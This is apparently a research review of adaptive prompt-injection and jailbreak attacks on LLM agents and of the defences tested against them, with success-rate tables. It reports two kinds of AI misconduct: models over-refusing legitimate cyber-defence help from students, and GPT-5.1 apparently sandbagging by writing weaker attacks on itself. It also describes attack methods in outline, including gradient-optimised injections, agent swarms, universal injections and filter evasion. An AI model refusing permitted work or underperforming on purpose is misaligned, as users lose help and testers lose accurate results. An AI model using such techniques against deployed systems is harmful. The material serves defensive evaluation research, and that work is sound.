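In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences: three detectors, four ways of changing the input, and further training on attacks. They used two small agents, based on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, in 100 scenarios. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent, and the best defence cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then built an attack for each defence using gradient methods, mostly versions of GCG. These attacks succeeded more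 than 50% of the time against every defence they tried on either agent.

Part of that rise is the difference between a plain injection and an optimised one. For two defences, however, they also tried strings that GCG had optimised against the undefended agent. The first defence, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, which usually includes GCG's gibberish strings. The second rewords incoming text to break up such strings.

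| Defence | Agent | Optimised without regard to the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns use optimised attacks, so most of the difference between them comes from tailoring the attack to the defence. The perplexity filter caught 65% of the ordinary GCG strings but only 1% of those made to read more naturally. Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and tested each defence separately, so the results don't show what an attacker without that access could do against several defences at once.

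*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) instead studies attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, including planted instructions, insecure code and attempts to extract private data. In each scenario, an attacker model has up to 15 rounds. The attacker can see all the earlier rounds, but the target sees only the current one. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took both roles, in 945 contests overall.

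| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives a slightly higher range for all 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The rates were still rising when the rounds ended.

An attacker with 15 tries should win more often than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing between tries. To check for this, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that had 15 tries but couldn't see its earlier ones. It won none of 36 contests, while the attacker that could see them won 13. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

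In another small experiment, attacks succeeded in 31% of contests when the target could remember earlier rounds and in 57% when it could not. An attacker who can keep opening new sessions is therefore more dangerous than one limited to a single conversation.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the full sequence of inputs from 62 winning contests. The sequences worked again 67% of the time against the same target, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. A static test built from attacks on one model can therefore make another model look safer than it is.

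One of their results is more favourable to prompting defences than those of Nasr and colleagues. They added a paragraph instructing the target to prefer its original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph eliminated successful attacks in two scenarios that relied on a false claim of authority, but made no difference in one that involved leaking a password. The attacker had only 15 rounds, and might have found a way around the paragraph with more.

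### Why defences fail, and one proposed repair

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trace these failures to two causes. First, most defences check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker writes that text and can change its appearance while keeping its purpose. Second, defences that rely on training use examples that cover too few kinds of attack.

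He and colleagues tested seven existing defences and an undefended model on AgentDojo, and compared the most successful static attack on each with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher. These gaps are smaller than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, but they may still overstate the effect of adapting the attack, because the static figures cover 420 cases while the adaptive ones cover only 40, drawn from cases where the model was vulnerable.

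Training a model on adaptive attacks is an obvious defence, but it can make the model more vulnerable to other attacks. He et al. tried this with examples from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which had converged on variations of two successful templates. The model learned to resist those, but its failure rate on an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The paper's own defence, RETA, tries to fix both problems. The first stage trains an attacker, which earns a reward for succeeding and an additional one for using a strategy unlike those already found. To measure novelty, a language model describes each attack's strategy, and a program checks how well a running dictionary of known strategies accounts for the description. In the second stage, the defended model learns to reason before each action about whether it follows from the user's request, which an attacker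 can't change however they word an email. The model earns rewards both for resisting the injection and for finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

The reasoning step seems to help by itself. After ordinary training on attacks, the attack success rate against the small Qwen model was 19.6% for unfamiliar static attacks and 40.0% for an evolutionary search. With reasoning added, the rates were 4.2% and 27.5%, so the static test alone would still have made the problem look nearly solved. The full method kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The averages on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, or 7 and 9 successes in 240 cases (40 per attack).

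He and colleagues let the six attacks search against the finished defence, which is more than many developers have done. But they chose the attacks themselves and tested only two small models. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to wait for others to attack the defence before trusting it.

Other developers have begun to include adaptive tests, with mixed results. *The Model Knows Better* describes a defence for systems in which several models discuss a medical case.

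*The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports that attacks designed around the defence succeeded in 3–14% of cases. An attacker that could rewrite its text up to five times succeeded in 27–35%, compared with 54–84% without the defence. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspect passages from documents. An attack designed with full knowledge of the filter succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one set of documents and 23.2% on another.

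A shared adaptive attack would make such results less dependent on each developer's choices. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier benchmarks and found that all used static attacks. The paper's own platform includes an attacker model that rewrites an injection according to how it failed, for instance because a filter caught it or the target model ignored it. This attack got past many of the defences tested.

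### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks against each version of its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an attacker plants an email or calendar entry to make the model send out a secret, such as a passport number, from earlier in the conversation. The attacker doesn't know the secret or the conversation. It tunes the planted text on one set of invented conversations, and the success rate is the share of new conversations in which its best single text works. This is harder for the attacker than Nasr and colleagues' test, which allowed a different attack for every scenario.

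Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on their static tests. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, since an injection is also an instruction. Training Gemini 2.5 on the attacks made it more resistant without noticeably reducing its other abilities, though Shi and colleagues don't consider training sufficient by itself.

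Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested newer versions. They write that the older static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents, in eight teams of two, that share notes and a list of the best attempts so far. Each agent may query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, the success rates over 100 scenarios were:

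| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

The planted instructions in this test were harmless, such as logging a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source when it can't rely on knowing what a cyberattack looks like. They also switched off the protections that Google puts around the model. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a criminal would succeed against the finished product.

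A smaller experiment came closer to that by running a version of the attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections on and AgentDojo's malicious goals. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. An existing automated attack succeeded in 2. The protections may explain only part of the low success rate, because the experiment also used a different attacker model and a much smaller budget.

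### Restricting what the agent can do

The defences described so far all try to stop a model from being fooled. Another approach assumes the model will be fooled and limits the damage. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call takes effect. For the email assistant, a rule might allow messages only to people the user has named. An ordinary program applies the rule, so the stranger's email can't change the outcome of the check, however persuasive it is to the model.

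Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that developers have tested out-of-band defences mostly with static attacks, the same practice that made earlier defences look strong. They attacked what seemed to be Progent's weakest point, its use of a language model that writes the rules and can relax them based on what the agent reads. They therefore designed their injection to make the forbidden action look like a routine part of the job.

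| Setting | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the static one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. They used one handwritten template and did not revise it after failures, so this was a much weaker test than the searches that broke the other defences. The agent was also weak, based on a model with 7 billion parameters. Progent's developers had found similarly low attack success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with a stronger model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this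 kind, though they acknowledge that one such test can prove little.

Defending the agent with Progent cut the share of user tasks it completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

CaMeL, a stricter design, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left it and similar systems out of their study because the attack would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. For example, a user who asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar wants the email to influence what the assistant does next. Restricting actions also doesn't stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading. CaMeL's developers have shown that it can leak information indirectly, such as through the errors a program raises.

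### Is the attacker's effort realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and detailed knowledge of the defence. A stranger attacking an email assistant by email might get only a few tries before someone noticed, and would never see a filter's confidence score. If real attackers are this limited, a defence that fails after hundreds of attempts in a laboratory could still be good enough in practice.

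Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely, as encryption does, on an attack needing more computing power than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break in a day doesn't meet that standard.

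This is a fair reply to a developer who claims that a defence is robust. It is less useful to a firm deciding whether a filter is worth installing, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. But their results suggest that successful attacks often took modest effort. Depending on the defence, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini.

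An attacker who can buy access to the same assistant can practise on a private account, where the victim won't see the failed attempts, and send only the finished email. Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks of this kind, which someone could develop once and use on many people. Jain and colleagues' replayed attacks worked again on the same model two times out of three, which suggests that this approach is practical. Practising is harder if the defence is private, because the attacker then has to use the real system, where the operator can limit the number of attempts and watch for suspicious ones.

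The objection carries more weight for the strongest recent models. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320, so an operator who could cut an attacker off after a few dozen queries would probably see a success rate below 13%.

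## Does a stronger attacker model break more targets?

Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries when attacking itself. Kurakin and colleagues also used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, with the same number of queries. None of them succeeded in any of the 100 scenarios, so a developer with only these weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score.

Stronger attackers usually break more targets. It is less clear how much difference the attacker makes, and whether a tester can predict it from the models' scores on other tests.

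### More than 600 pairs of models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied both questions for jailbreaks by testing more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 targets. The attackers were open models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5), with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Aligned models often decline to write attacks, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals to compare capability alone. The targets included the original versions of these models and closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

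Panfilov and colleagues tested each pair on the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench. They used four attack methods: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites a request once in a persuasive form without using the target's reply. The methods had similar budgets of up to 25 tries per behaviour. A separate judge scored every reply afterwards, and a behaviour counted as a success if any try worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

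The measure of attacker capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, including law, psychology and engineering. The attackers scored between 0.15 and 0.62. An attacker's average success across the targets rose almost in a straight line with its score.

The paper gives this rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another (1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly). The first version, which used only PAIR and Crescendo, gave 0.84 in both places. So 0.88 is probably the figure for all four methods, and 0.84 was probably left over from the first version.

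Some features of the design may inflate both figures. To save money, the researchers left the weakest attackers out of the Crescendo tests and ran TAP against closed targets only with the strongest. Since only the best result for each pair counted, stronger attackers had more chances to score high. A message in the wrong format also counted as a failed try, so formatting errors caused some of the smallest models' failures. With PAIR alone, on a smaller set of pairs, the correlation was still clear but weaker, at 0.67 on HarmBench and 0.62 on ClearHarm, a second set of requests about catastrophic risks.

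The attack method also made a difference. TAP did best overall and PAP worst, although PAP did comparatively well against the better-protected targets. Crescendo did worse than PAIR on a similar budget. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to the strength of GPT-4, which Russinovich and colleagues had used as the attacker model.

### The capability gap

More capable models were also harder to break, so an attacker's score can't predict much until one knows the target's. Panfilov and colleagues therefore combined the two scores into a capability gap:

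gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is ahead. The logit stretches the two ends of the scale. Going from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54 to a model's logit, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50.

For each target, they then fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

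logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

Here the ASR is the share of the 50 behaviours on which the attacker succeeded at least once. The slope k describes how quickly success rises as the attacker gets stronger, and b sets the success rate when the attacker and target have equal scores. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages, flattening near 0% and 100%.

The paper gives k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 for the median curve, but its appendix suggests that these values shouldn't be put directly into the equation above, where they give a 31% success rate at equal scores. The appendix lists separate fits for 27 targets. Of the 23 that belong to the general curve, 19 have a positive b, and the median b is 1.23. These fits come from the first version's two attack methods, but adding methods can only raise the best result for an attacker-target pair.

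The likeliest explanation is a change of convention. One of the paper's graphs labels the curve as 1/(1 + e^(−k × gap + b)), and in that formula a negative b makes success more likely. The median line would then be

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap + 0.79.

This also agrees better with the paper's statement that attackers are highly effective as long as they match or exceed the target. The choice of sign changes the predictions a great deal:

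| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR with +0.79 | Predicted ASR with −0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | +1.25 | 95% | 80% |

With the positive sign, an attacker that scores 0.62 would still succeed on half the behaviours against a target that scores 0.72. Under either sign, a target becomes less safe whenever someone releases a better attacker, even if the target hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems when a much stronger open model appears.

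### Targets that don't fit the curve

Targets vary widely around the median curve. According to the individual fits in the appendix, an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on 2% of behaviours against Llama 2 7B, 14% against Llama 3 8B, 77% against Llama 3.3 70B and 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. This range is wider than the change in the median curve as the attacker goes from far behind its target to far ahead.

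Panfilov and colleagues treat four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) as outliers and exclude them from the general curve. These models resisted attackers that scored far above them, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. They gave every target the same safety instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference.

The stated reason for excluding the four models is poor fit, but the curve for Llama 3 8B explains 56% of the variation in its success rates, compared with 29% for o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both kept. Including the four models would lower the appendix's median b from 1.23 to 0.73 and the success rate at equal scores from 77% to 67%, so the exclusion doesn't change the curve very much. The bigger problem is that a tester can't know beforehand whether a new target will behave like Llama 2 or like Qwen2.5.

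The strongest targets are the most relevant test, since every attacker in the study scored below them. Panfilov and colleagues held out the closed reasoning models and found that the curve for the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results for these models well. But the models' individual fits are among the weakest in the study, and most of their slopes are shallow. At a gap of −1.25, the fits for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro give success rates of 24% to 38%, compared with 20% for the median curve. A developer who relied on the median could therefore underestimate how often attacks on such a model succeed.

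The researchers tested the open models themselves and didn't let them reason step by step before answering. For the closed target models, they took scores from a benchmarking website or the developer's own documents. If the closed models were allowed to reason in those tests, they would look further ahead of the attackers than they would under equal conditions.

### What makes a good attacker?

An attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in the social sciences, including psychology, than with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness, and recommend that developers measure these abilities before releasing a model. The idea is plausible because all four attack methods use ordinary language, as a human con artist would.

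The correlation doesn't show that social skill causes the success. A model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so few of the 22 attackers, which come from five families, have psychology scores that differ much from their chemistry scores.

The science scores may also have been less reliable. The attackers had to answer physics questions without any working, which is an odd way to test physics. Some science scores also changed a lot when the researchers removed the attackers' refusals. Qwen2.5 32B's chemistry score rose from 0.31 to 0.49, while no score outside science and engineering changed by more than 0.08. Noise of this kind weakens a correlation even when the underlying skill matters just as much. A better test would be to improve one attacker's grasp of psychology, leave its other abilities unchanged, and check whether it breaks more targets.

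Kurakin and colleagues propose that attack success is related to a different skill, the ability to find and exploit software flaws. They compared five models' success as prompt-injection attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, which tests that skill. Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker and had by far the highest ExploitBench score, 87.4%. Two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, came next on both measures. Kimi succeeded in slightly more scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash (91% to GLM's roughly 89%), although GLM scored much higher on ExploitBench (54.4% to Kimi's 32.2%).

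Five models are too few to establish a link between an attacker model's strength and its success rate, and Kurakin and colleagues leave the question for further study. The measurements are also noisy. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against 3.6 Flash in 83% of scenarios in this comparison, but in 89% in the paper's main results. That six-point gap is as large as most of the gaps between attackers.

The paper's description of Argon's attacks doesn't clearly show that technical skill mattered more than social skill. Argon's agents checked the shared list of best attempts more often and converged on promising ideas sooner. They were also better at making the planted action look like a necessary part of the user's task, and at wording it so that the target did not treat it as suspicious.

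Some capable models are poor attackers for reasons that a knowledge test wouldn't reveal. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. An attacker succeeded on a harmful request if a reply to it received the highest possible harm rating. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%.

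Qwen3 235B is a large and generally capable model, but it struggled as an attacker. It kept telling the target what it planned to do, although its instructions forbade this. It also confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Some of this behavior may be a mild form of refusal, which Panfilov and colleagues had tried to eliminate from their attackers and Hagendorff and colleagues had not.

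Training can also raise a model's attacking skill. A later revision of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites specially trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues concede that their capability-gap measure might miss such an improvement, because the attacker's MMLU-Pro score would stay low. They add that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

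### A better judge inside the loop

Many attack programs use an expensive model as the judge that scores each reply during the search. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the expense is worthwhile by running PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and changing only this judge. They used the separate HarmBench judge at the end to determine which attacks had worked.

More capable judges agreed more closely with the HarmBench judge. They also raised the success rate of the single try that the judge in the loop ranked highest. But the success rate over all 25 tries stayed nearly the same regardless of the judge.

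Suppose 3 of an attacker's 25 messages for a request work. A judge that picks one at random will choose a working message 12% of the time, and a perfect judge will always choose one. Over all 25 tries, however, the request counts as a success with either judge, because at least one message worked. A better judge could raise the success rate over all 25 tries only if its feedback led the attacker to write better messages, and in this experiment it apparently didn't.

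TAP did far worse when Mehrotra and colleagues gave it a weaker judge, but TAP relies on its judge to choose which attempts to develop and when to stop. In the version of PAIR that Panfilov and colleagues used, the attacker always made all its tries, so a false alarm from the judge didn't end the attack early.

A tester who can check every reply afterwards may therefore do better to spend money on the attacker than on the judge in the loop. But both attackers in the experiment were small, and a stronger model might make better use of a good judge's comments.

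### The forecast for human testers

If success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, an attacker with fixed capability, such as a human, will do worse as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues assigned a human tester an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and used the median curve to forecast how well that tester would do against future models.

With b read as above, the human tester would succeed on 69% of behaviours against a target that also scored 0.898, 37% against one at 0.95 and 3% against one at 0.99. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red teaming will become much less effective once models surpass people in general capability, and sooner if developers protect future models as heavily as Meta protected the early Llamas.

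The steepness of this decline depends on how the gap is defined. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions, and the log of the ratio of the two scores fitted their data marginally better than the logit gap. They chose the logit gap because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had hardly any models to test. With the log ratio, a person scoring 0.898 and a model with a perfect score would be about as far apart as two models scoring 0.54 and 0.60, and the forecast would show only a slight decline. It isn't yet clear from the data whether human testers will become nearly useless or only slightly less effective.

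A single exam score also probably can't represent a human attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which the attack methods in their study did not do.

Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest between human testers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This looks like the predicted decline, but these are old attacks replayed against new targets, so the result doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could adapt their attacks.

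### Newer attackers and prompt injection

The Google DeepMind experiment partly tests the capability gap on much newer models, though it used prompt injection. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
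| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Argon was the best attacker against every target. The three Flash models performed similarly as attackers, and 3.7 Flash was no better on average than 3.6 Flash. The choice of attacker mattered most for moderately robust targets. Replacing 3.8 Flash with Argon added 39 percentage points against 3.7 Flash but only 2 against Kimi K3, which nearly every attack already broke.

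If success depended only on the capability gap between attacker and target, every model would succeed about equally often when attacking itself. The rates were 83% for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Something other than the gap must have improved between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, and Google's training against injections is an obvious candidate.

The three open models at the bottom of the table also suggest that a target's general capability is a poor guide to its resistance to injection. They do well on standard capability tests, as Kurakin and colleagues note, but resist injection very badly. Resistance seems to differ by developer in the same way when the attackers are human. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found notably lower success rates against the Claude and GPT families than against others in a public competition. These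 results don't refute the curve for jailbreaks, which are a different task.

An attacker's experience can matter as much as the underlying model. Kurakin and colleagues usually gave their agents a list of strategies, which they had compiled by attacking an older Gemini model. They tested attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash with this list, with no list, and with a list that started empty and grew after every success. With 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the success rate was 9% with no list, 27% with the prepared one and 39% with the growing one. The prepared list barely helped Argon, which reached 65% without it and 66% with it, but the growing list raised its success rate to 95%.

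Reading the target's private reasoning also helps a weak attacker. With this access, 3.8 Flash's success rate rose from 27% to 39% against itself and from 0% to 8% against Argon.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* comes closer to a controlled comparison of attackers. It ran TAP on 80 pairs of tasks and goals from AgentDojo, first with GPT-5 as the attacker and then with the smaller GPT-5 mini, and kept everything else the same. In one version, the attacker wrote an injection for a particular task, and in the other, it wrote a universal injection meant to work across many tasks. The rates below are per attempt.

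| Injection | Target | GPT-5 mini attacking | GPT-5 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one task | Qwen3 4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| For one task | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Universal | Qwen3 4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Universal | GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker was 1.2 to 1.6 times as successful with injections written for one task, and 4.2 to 11.8 times as successful with universal ones. A universal injection can't exploit the details of a particular task, so it has to rely on something more general, which GPT-5 mini rarely found. This could matter outside the laboratory, since a criminal who plants text on a public web page doesn't know what its readers have asked their assistants to do.

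The universal results come from only four optimisation runs for each attacker and target, so one unusually good injection could change them substantially. GPT-5 mini also refused to write attacks more often than GPT-5 did, so some of its disadvantage came from refusals.

### When the attacker changes between tests

Testers want to use the best attacker available, which makes it hard to compare a new target with an old one. Franco (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence that tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests using TAP and PAP. Across the two methods, attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against the newest model, Fable 5.1.

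In the several months between the first two tests and the third, Franco replaced the attacker, Qwen3 32B, with the newer Qwen3.8 27B, and the scorer that guided TAP's search also changed. These changes may partly explain why Anthropic's safeguards appear to have improved and then got worse. Franco therefore describes the results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as a comparison between pairs of attacker and target.

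The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because the attacker was the same. For Fable 5.1, the results fit either explanation. TAP's success rate rose from 5.0% against Fable 5 to 8.8% against Fable 5.1, while PAP's rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. PAP gets no feedback from the target, so each attempt depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one message, and a better writer might improve PAP's results more than those of a long search like TAP. Franco's interpretation is that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

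## Why do some aligned models refuse to write attacks, and what does that do to a test?

Panfilov and colleagues compared attackers that didn't refuse. But most testers use models as developers release them, and some of those models, such as GPT-5 mini, sometimes refuse to write attacks.

If the attacker model refuses to write an attack, the target hasn't been tested. A program that records only successes and failures will log that refusal as though the target had refused an attack, so the target will look safer than it is.

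### Why the request looks like misuse

To get a jailbreak from an attacker model, a tester has to tell it what the target is supposed to refuse, such as writing a convincing scam email, and ask for a message that will make the target do it. Safety training teaches models to decline requests like this. A criminal could send the same words, and the model usually has no other evidence of who is asking.

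*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people who have legitimate reasons for asking. It analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. None of the models refused to help with log analysis.

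In these figures, Campbell and colleagues counted not only flat refusals, but also vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional. They searched the replies for phrases typical of these responses. Some of the students may have got something useful from a reply counted as a refusal.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such terms and that they account for roughly one in eight refusals, so the words themselves can explain only a small share of refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used security terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole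 request scored 0.827. The models apparently respond to how close a request is in meaning to a harmful one. A request to write a prompt injection is probably closer than most of what the students asked.

A model also can't verify that a tester has permission. When students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying that they were taking part in the competition, models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% when students didn't mention it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which they are often false. Students may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something risky. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both security terms and a claim of authorisation, seems to come from only about ten requests.

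Providers also add filters. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns that real-time safeguards may block some outputs, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules. A refusal rate measured through a commercial service therefore reflects both the model and the filters, and it can change when the provider updates either.

### How often attacker models refuse

The students wanted help with defence, but models can be much less willing to attack another model. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports in *ADVERSA* that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests, which made it useless as an attacker for the study.

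Refusal rates vary a great deal between model families. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained single models to play both attacker and target. As the attacker, a model had to rewrite a given request so that it would get past the target. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 1,144 of 4,527 cases (25.27%), while three Qwen2.5 models refused in fewer than 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the original Llama model's tendency to refuse too much.

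The 25% figure comes from samples that Liu and colleagues took partway through training, not from Llama as Meta released it. The training used the same parameters to write attacks and to respond to harmful requests, and it rewarded refusing those requests. They think this caution can carry over into attack writing. The Qwen models showed no such effect after the same training, so the starting model clearly matters, but chance seems to matter too. In one Llama training run, the model had begun to refuse by step 200, while in another with prompts in the same order, it had not. Liu and colleagues saw the behaviour in fewer than 10% of the saved versions of the model, so a rate pooled from three of them could depend heavily on which three they chose.

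How often a model refuses can also depend on the test setup. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested agents built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated workplaces. In the ordinary setup, a separate session of the same model wrote the attacks, and 13.9% of tasks had a refusal. When the session under test also had to write the next attack on itself, 47.8% of tasks had a refusal, and the attack success rate (ASR) per task fell from 63.2% to 46.2%.

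Most of that increase came from GPT-5.1 running in an agent program called OpenClaw, where refusals rose from almost none to 84.0% of tasks. When GPT-5.1 ran in OpenAI's own agent software and had to attack itself, it refused in only 3.6% of tasks. But its success rate with direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%, so it must have been writing weaker attacks without refusing. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but they don't claim to know why the model did it. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all of this loss.

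Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks in every test setup Kang and colleagues used. They write in their appendix that they have yet to publish their criteria for detecting a refusal, so these figures may include refusals to carry out an attack as well as refusals to write one.

### Penetration tests with almost no refusals

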